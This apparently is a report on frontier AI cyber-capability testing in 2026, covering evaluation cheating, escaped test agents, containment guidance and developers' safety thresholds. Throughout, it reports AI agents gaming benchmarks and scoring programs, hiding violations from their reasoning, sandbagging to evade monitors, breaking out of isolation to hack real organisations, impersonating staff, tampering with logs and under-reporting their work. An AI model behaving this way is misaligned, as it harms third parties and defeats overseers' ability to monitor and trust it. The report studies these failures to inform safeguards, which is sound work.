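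AISI had another language model look for cheating in the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by checking it against examples they had found by hand. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cheating. If a monitor caught four in five cheating runs and raised no false alarms, AISI would measure a true rate of 17.6% as 14.1%.

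The rates count both successful and failed attempts. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. As far as AISI knows, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores, though cheating that nobody noticed could have done so.

Asking the model did not settle the question, although it would be much simpler. Models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. They may have misunderstood the rules, so a denial doesn't show whether a model is hiding something. Their written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases, The Decoder reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40%. In other cases,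 a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Cheating affected METR's measurements more seriously. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts:

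| Treatment of a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | over 270 hours | – |

The rule for scoring cheats can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, with one honest success, one honest failure and six cheats. Its success rate is 12.5% if cheats count as failures and 87.5% if they count as successes. Discarding the cheats gives 50%, based on only two attempts.

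METR's usual rule of counting cheats as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust, so cheating prevented it from measuring the time horizon as it had set out to do. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, which is a reasonable judgement.

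### Recognising a test, and failing on purpose

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed "substantial situational awareness". A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could, in principle, behave well only in the test.

METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR reasoned that the monitoring would probably also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. By the same logic, a later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

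GPT-6 Astra, released ten weeks later, is a case of this kind. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag without detection. The drop in flags could therefore reflect better behaviour, poorer detection or both.

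OpenAI believes that Astra is better aligned, and its other alignment tests support this. The worrying results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so, not that it tends to. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

Sandbagging casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones, because a model can fail on purpose but cannot fake taking over a network. It therefore gives no reason to doubt Astra's eleven successes on AISI's Zero Energy range. Astra's lack of progress at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests is more open to doubt, though no published evidence suggests that it sandbagged there. This matters because developers and governments rely on low scores to conclude that a model is safe, and evaluators can no longer rely on reading the model's reasoning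 to confirm those scores.

Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it is. An agent that mistakes a real company for a fictional target may attack it without being inclined to attack companies it knows are real. This ambiguity affects the incidents of 2026, in which agents meant to attack simulated systems attacked real ones.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest of these incidents began in July, when OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used a previously unknown flaw in shared software to get online and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According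 to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The agents were trying to do well on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. If nobody had noticed, the benchmark would have recorded their skill at deceiving the scoring program as skill at hacking.

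SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, which also reached four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models and datasets it hosts, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte*. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

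OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI's models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the behaviour to more than two months before the breach. The outside investigation reveals little about this period because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July.

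OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its product guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Its plans include tighter network limits, regular security tests, monitoring of the agents' reasoning, changes to training and a central team for incidents. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* reports that OpenAI also delayed some of its research, and that Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company.

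### One error, three developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had worked in test environments run by an outside company. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions described an offline simulation.

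In one of the three cases, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic paused the evaluations concerned and added safeguards.

OpenAI disclosed a similar case, separate from the Hugging Face breach. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real site, treating it as part of the exercise.

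The outside company in that case was Irregular. Sibenco states that the Anthropic cases and an incident at Meta also arose in Irregular's test environment. Irregular has attributed the incidents its customers disclosed to a single problem in one scenario, which would mean that Meta's incident had the same cause. It fixed the problem, notified those affected and began rechecking its environments. When several developers rely on the same testing company, one error can affect all of them, and each may discover it separately and late.

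These cases are weaker evidence about the models' inclinations than the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents broke out of their isolated environment. In Irregular's environment, models attacked a target they had been instructed to attack, which turned out to be real.

### Google's Gemini and an impossible task

Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar. *Gemini: agenti AI aggirano i blocchi e attaccano un sito reale* ("Gemini: AI agents bypass blocks and attack a real site"), an article from TecnoAndroid, reports that the research company Trajectory Labs identified the agents in its October tests as Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI, the affected organisation, which maintains the FrontierMath benchmark, has not independently verified which model was involved.

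Trajectory Labs tested what agents would do when given an impossible task. It told them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly ordered them not to give up. It left the model's usual protections on, gave the agents internet access and did not ask for Epoch's consent. On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's website for administrators' passwords and private evaluation logs. Epoch noticed and set up decoys, including a channel for messaging its staff. Within three hours, it received 36,411 requests to one decoy and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees.

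Trajectory Labs discovered the activity by reading transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. Three days later, some agents recognised that they were on a copy and returned to the real site. Trajectory Labs has since admitted shortcomings in its procedures, including the lack of consent.

The test shows that agents may recognise a replica and choose the original instead, which undermines the common practice of using replicas to protect outsiders. Because the test was designed to provoke misconduct, it cannot show how often Gemini would behave this way in normal use.

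### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July, in which the institute used seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and allowed the agents online to download tools, so their going online was not an escape. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

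In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier posts so they looked harmless. It also left accounts and instructions online for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but that figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so again. The runs were not independent, because later agents built on what an earlier one had left, and AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort.

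Several features of the set-up contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since earlier models had not seemed to need this. It also had not built a system to watch the runs as they happened. But some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way, so the errors do not fully explain the behaviour. AISI is also not certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

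AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, after the activity had gone on for up to three days, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. It then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left, and planned an outside review by METR. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

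### Reading the record

Transcript review uncovered the cases at Anthropic and Trajectory Labs, and most of what AISI knows about its own, but it usually happens too late to prevent harm. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Few evaluators can read 141,000 runs by hand, so most depend on automated monitors, which miss some cases.

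The record may also be false. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fakes. Evaluators therefore need records that the agent cannot alter, such as the logs of the systems it contacts. SC Media's column on testing contracts says every run should also leave a record of its configuration, so that evaluators who later find an error can tell which results it affected. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst.

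### Keeping agents inside

Three governments issued advice on containment within three months. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended that organisations using agents for riskier work block network access by default and permit only the connections a task needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In October, the US agencies responsible for standards, signals intelligence and cyber security (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices for developers and evaluators. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers and evaluators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It also recommends that evaluators discard infrastructure after one use and limit communication between agents. These measures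 address the message board at OpenAI and the accounts that AISI's agent left for its successors.

The Australian guidance, published on 12 November, deals most directly with capability tests. Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* concentrates on tests in which agents can run code or use networks, or in which evaluators have reduced the model's safeguards to see its full cyber ability. The agency advises evaluators to:

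- work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- limit those permissions, and use credentials that expire soon and that staff can quickly revoke;
- rehearse emergency shutdowns;
- fix weaknesses and apply the lessons of earlier incidents.

It also warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. The year's incidents support this. A model that had been told it was offline still went online, and the Gemini agents attacked Epoch's site with their protections on. Clear instructions still help, and the US practices call for them, but something outside the model has to enforce the limits.

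No such list can guarantee containment. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, so evaluators could not have fixed it in advance. Live monitoring and a rehearsed shutdown might still have ended the attack within hours.

Isolating a test from the internet may also understate what a model could do for real attackers, who have internet access. Diario TI describes a proposal to test in stages, starting with simulated networks, then using monitored environments with approved destinations and decoys, and allowing contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases. Isolation may have only a modest effect on some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, solved Zero Energy without internet access.

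AISI plans to check that every task has a legitimate solution, but this is harder to do for a range like that one, which has no planted weakness. Impossible tasks seem to encourage misconduct, as at Trajectory Labs and in AISI's own runs. The hardest tests may therefore need the strictest isolation, because evaluators cannot rule out that the tasks are impossible.

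## What does a test result say about attacks in the real world?

When a model solves a cyber range, it shows that it can attack one network under conditions that testers chose. Whether real organisations are in more danger also depends on how often attackers try, whether they can get in, and whether anyone stops them. These quantities multiply:

successful attacks = attempts × P(getting in) × P(taking over once inside) × P(finishing before defenders react)

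The two Astra models raised the chance of taking over Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, to close to 1. AISI did not measure the other quantities.

Suppose that criminals using existing tools make 1,000 attempts a year. They get into the network 5% of the time, take it over in 60% of those cases, and finish in time in half of those takeovers, which makes 15 successful attacks. If they used a model that always took over the network once inside, and nothing else changed, the total would rise to 25. The model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what attackers could already do, would be 10 attacks. If the model were also so cheap that criminals made five times as many attempts, the total would rise to 125 and the marginal risk to 110. The numbers are invented, but they show that a model could add more danger by making attacks cheap than by making them more likely to succeed.

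### From the range to a real network

How realistic a test is depends on the target one has in mind. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened systems. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in expert-led tests the model used previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened browsers and wrote exploits that gain extra privileges on hardened operating systems. These findings may be compatible, because running code in a browser is only part of taking over a computer, and the testers may have meant different things by "hardened".

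Zero Energy did not test whether models could get into the network, because a setup error let them reach internal systems from the start. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. AISI plans to start some future runs outside the network, but unless it also simulates users, those runs will still leave out phishing, which works by deceiving people, because Zero Energy has no real users.

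Zero Energy also had no security team watching it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert team some time to notice it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. Keeping access matters most for espionage. Just Security, a law and policy journal, gives the example of the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people. A test that ends when the agent recovers a password shows little about whether the agent could stay hidden for months.

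An attacker also needs a model that won't refuse the request. The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. Such refusals will matter less once open-weight models catch up, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects in 2027.

Computing costs are a weaker barrier. KBY Technologies concludes that a median of $168 per successful run is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. That figure leaves out the cost of gaining access, avoiding detection and profiting from the attack. How much money the model saves an attacker also depends on what a skilled human team would charge for the same work.

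According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. AI could also help people who have the motive but lack the skill. In 2025 the NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. That is harder to believe now that an agent can take over a well-defended network when given only a goal.

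### How the NCSC read Zero Energy

The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on 1 December 2026, the same day as AISI's results. In it, Peter Haigh writes that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could on their own compromise some British enterprise networks, particularly those that do not meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, two British security standards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks.

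He did not estimate that proportion. He also declined to treat the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

This reading is careful, since a model that can take over a well-defended network can probably take over many with worse defences. Its weakest part is the claim that models could do this "on their own", which would include getting into the network in the first place. Zero Energy did not test whether models could get in, so the claim has to rest on what the NCSC knows about how exposed real networks are.

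Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. His practical advice, as Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine report it, was to:

- disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and keep track of what remains exposed and who owns it;
- fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days;
- watch continuously for intruders, and prepare to isolate and recover affected systems;
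- replace or take offline any internet-facing system that staff cannot scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that it may already be compromised;
- use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

Most of these measures make it harder for attackers to break in, while monitoring and rehearsal hinder those who do from completing an attack. Haigh acknowledged that the advice isn't new but said it has become more urgent. An organisation can follow it without first deciding how dangerous the models are, because the measures also hinder human attackers.

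### How benchmarks wear out

The age of a test also matters, because a benchmark loses its value once models score near the maximum or its answers end up in training data. ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, may have both problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Since the model might have seen older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second set from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, and the model scored 39.0% on that set.

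| OpenAI's test, without production safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym (also known flaws) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering), one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39.0%. The comparison between models is more useful. Astra's score is only 1.3 times its predecessor's on the old set, where Astra reached the maximum, but about seven times its predecessor's on the new one.

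The new set will also become less useful as later models train on text about those flaws. Some tests leave little room for higher scores even when they first appear, as Astra's results on SRE-Bench show. Just Security reports that frontier models scored close to zero on Irregular's expert-level challenges until mid-2025, but reached 60% by late autumn.

For an organisation deciding how quickly to install updates, the 39.0% may be more worrying than the 100%. Attackers don't have to discover a flaw if they can exploit a published one before their victims install the fix. Even state-linked intrusions often used flaws that already had a patch, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's annual review by the British trade association techUK.

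### What attackers have done with AI

Real attacks involve the defenders, users and motives that cyber ranges leave out, but accounts of them are much harder to check than test results. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded against a few. *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, from the newsletter digitalspirits, stresses that AI did 80–90% of the execution, while people chose the targets and authorised the attacks.

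Readers have reasons to be cautious about that percentage. It is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company did not publish the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes overstated its success, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. The percentage also measures a share of the work rather than of the difficulty, and choosing the right target may take few steps but a lot of skill.

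The marginal risk is uncertain too. A state-backed group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without AI, so AI probably helped mainly by letting fewer people attack more targets. If the account is broadly right, it also suggests that tests of unaided models missed something. In AISI's range tests of that period, models rarely found more than the easiest of three flags, yet a model of the same generation was apparently useful in real intrusions when people directed it.

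Reports of zero-days are easier to check, because a program's maintainers can confirm each flaw and judge how serious it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands, some of them decades old. Such a total is hard to interpret until maintainers have assessed the flaws. While OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra on the newer ExploitBench set, the model found and used two unknown flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to the maintainers. These finds are good evidence of what models can do, but not of real attacks. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* describes a case more relevant to attacks, reporting that Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI.

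In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. The AI use it observed in real attacks did not enable any new class of attack, and most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warns in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* of an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit old vulnerabilities on a huge scale. This suggests that AI has so far added danger mainly by increasing the number of attacks.

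That rise may have begun. According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The Department for Work and Pensions also suffered a major attack involving AI. Some of the increase could reflect greater awareness, since the NCSC published its warnings on 3 November and victims cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI. The increase would also mean less if the earlier numbers were very small.

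### Trials with human attackers

A controlled trial would better measure how much a model helps people. Researchers would randomly assign participants to attack the same test networks with or without the model, much as Hong and colleagues did for biology laboratory work. Such trials appear rare in cyber security, and AISI's work on Zero Energy did not include one. Claims about how much models help attackers therefore rest mostly on how agents perform on their own, expert judgement and reports of real attacks.

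Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%. If the control group had only a search engine, the trial would measure the uplift from AI in general. To measure the marginal risk of releasing one more model, researchers should instead give the control group the tools attackers already use, including older and open-weight models.

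As agents need less direction, an attacker's skill matters less, and the benefit may be that one person can run more attacks at once. Even a good trial would not measure this if each participant attacked only one network.

### Too high or too low?

Test results could overstate the danger because the ranges lack active defenders and AISI switches off the models' safeguards. They could also understate it, because attackers can spend more, try again and steer the model when it gets stuck. On SRE-Bench, allowing four attempts instead of one raised Astra's success rate from 88.0% to 99.2%.

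More attempts do not always help this much. With four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose only from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for it and the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to about 96%, so it must have kept failing many of the same tasks. In such cases, a hint from a person may help more than another attempt.

Which error is larger depends on the organisation. A company with forgotten systems on the internet and nobody watching its network may be in more danger than Zero Energy suggests, while one with few exposed systems and a capable security team is probably in less danger. The second company's risk is harder to judge until evaluators test the strongest models against people or software that respond to an intrusion.

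### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models. If this halved each attempt's chance of success, the 1,000 attempts in the earlier example would produce 12.5 successful attacks instead of 25, which is fewer than the 15 before the new model existed. With five times as many attempts, there would still be 62.5. Whether a model does more good than harm therefore depends on how quickly each side adopts it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. These counts don't show which side AI will favor, because it could strengthen some of the arguments and weaken others.

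Anthropic did not initially release Mythos Preview to the public, but let software companies use it first, through Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws. In a pilot of the British government's Project DROMOS, frontier AI found hundreds of potential vulnerabilities in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Paul Chichester of the NCSC says AI is finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. AISI and the NCSC also see uses in detecting and investigating attacks and in automating the response. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a case study by the NCSC and Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, describes work to test frontier models in real government defence, because artificial environments give only a limited understanding.

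Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The Record reports that the NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which new vulnerabilities appear faster than most organisations can deal with them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI will not strengthen defences automatically. The benefits may also be uneven. Just Security points out that criminals have long targeted small businesses, local hospitals and schools, which are less able to afford the best protection. A wave of patches could even put them in more danger for a time, because each published fix can show attackers where to look in systems that nobody has updated.

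## How do developers turn test results into decisions?

After testing a model, a developer has to decide whether to release it, who may use it and what protections it needs. Most leading developers have published policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, on how they make these decisions. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to write these frameworks, and laws in California and the European Union now refer to them.

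A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must put certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these rules to three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to help build better AI). Each area has a High and a Critical level. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage from inside the company's research systems before release.

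According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies also tend to cover when and how thoroughly to test, who oversees the process, and when the company would halt development.

### Three companies' cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of its member companies. Most have some version of two thresholds, one for a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one for a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats finding zero-days as a major step. The table gives the thresholds of three developers as of January 2026. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026.

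| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI | Critical | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help |
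| Anthropic | Cyber operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model does, so testers can try to observe it. Google DeepMind's threshold describes the resulting harm, which is closer to what people care about. But testers can't estimate expected harm from a test score without also estimating how many attackers would use the model and what they could already do. Anthropic's threshold depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's.

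The forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on how much uplift is significant or what counts as state-of-the-art security. It also notes that most thresholds concern attackers with little skill, and that frameworks generally omit the skilled, well-funded groups that could do the most harm.

Other kinds of threshold have problems too. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Developers could set a limit on risk itself, but they can't yet estimate it reliably. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. AISI's Zero Energy range tests for something close to this, but leaves out the initial break-in.

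No single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together, such as whether the model finds zero-days, writes complex malware or attacks hardened targets on its own. It also advises them to compare the model's abilities with what attackers can already do using other tools. The forum admits that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

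### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' best score on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and six months later it had to consider whether Astra was Critical.

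A model is Critical in cyber security if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity level in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, with no human intervention.
- It can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. This is in the spirit of the cautious rule of thumb that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023.

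OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on the latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It gave both Astra's test results and the Hugging Face breach as reasons, so the results alone may not have led to the pause.

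The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. In the Hugging Face incident, detection had taken days.

OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It cited Astra's results on ExploitBench, including the two zero-days Astra found during those tests, as well as assessments led by experts. In the expert-led assessments, Astra wrote an exploit that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

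OpenAI's summary of its finding follows the wording of the condition about zero-days. The evidence it published shows that Astra can attack hardened systems, but covers only one browser and one operating system, too few to count as "many". It is also unclear how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and it had reason to be cautious, since wrongly rating a model below Critical would be more dangerous than wrongly rating it Critical. But OpenAI also had a commercial incentive, because a Critical rating advertises the model to security customers.

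Later results support the designation. In AISI's tests on Zero Energy, Astra took over a hardened network when given only a goal, although it did not have to break in from outside. This bears on the condition about whole attacks. In November, OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown.

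The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the Critical threshold extremely high. OpenAI later designated a model as Critical, less than 17 months after publishing the framework.

### Who may use it

Despite Astra's rating, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the standard its framework sets. It released the model two days later, with different access for different users.

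The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. GPT-6 Cyber went to selected customers of a separate tier, Daybreak Red, which covers authorised work such as writing exploits and testing networks by attacking them.

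Staged access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same help. It also lets the developer discover weaknesses in its safeguards while few people have the full model. But it inconveniences legitimate users, and OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt long-running tasks that have little to do with security.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a capability threshold

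OpenAI made its next decision on a different basis, a model's conduct. In late September, the company withdrew the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. High cyber capability was not in itself an obstacle, since OpenAI had already released a model rated Critical.

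Capability thresholds don't cover cases where a model exceeds its instructions well. A company can decide in advance that a model able to attack hardened systems needs certain safeguards, but it is harder to decide how often a model may exceed its instructions before the company should withhold it. This is partly because the rate depends on the tasks and on whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

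The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November shows how much discretion developers still have. OpenAI found that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles it had met out of its reports on its work. This looks similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 here, but OpenAI has not set a public limit that would let outsiders check whether it applied the same standard to both.

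OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as at release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, already divides protection into three stages: isolating models during research, testing and monitoring their behavior when staff use them, and guarding against misuse and model misbehavior after release.

### Arguing that a model cannot do it

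Whatever the threshold, a developer needs a way to get from test results to the conclusion that a release is safe. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what one might look like for cyber risk. In the template, the developer argues that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards, which is called an inability argument.

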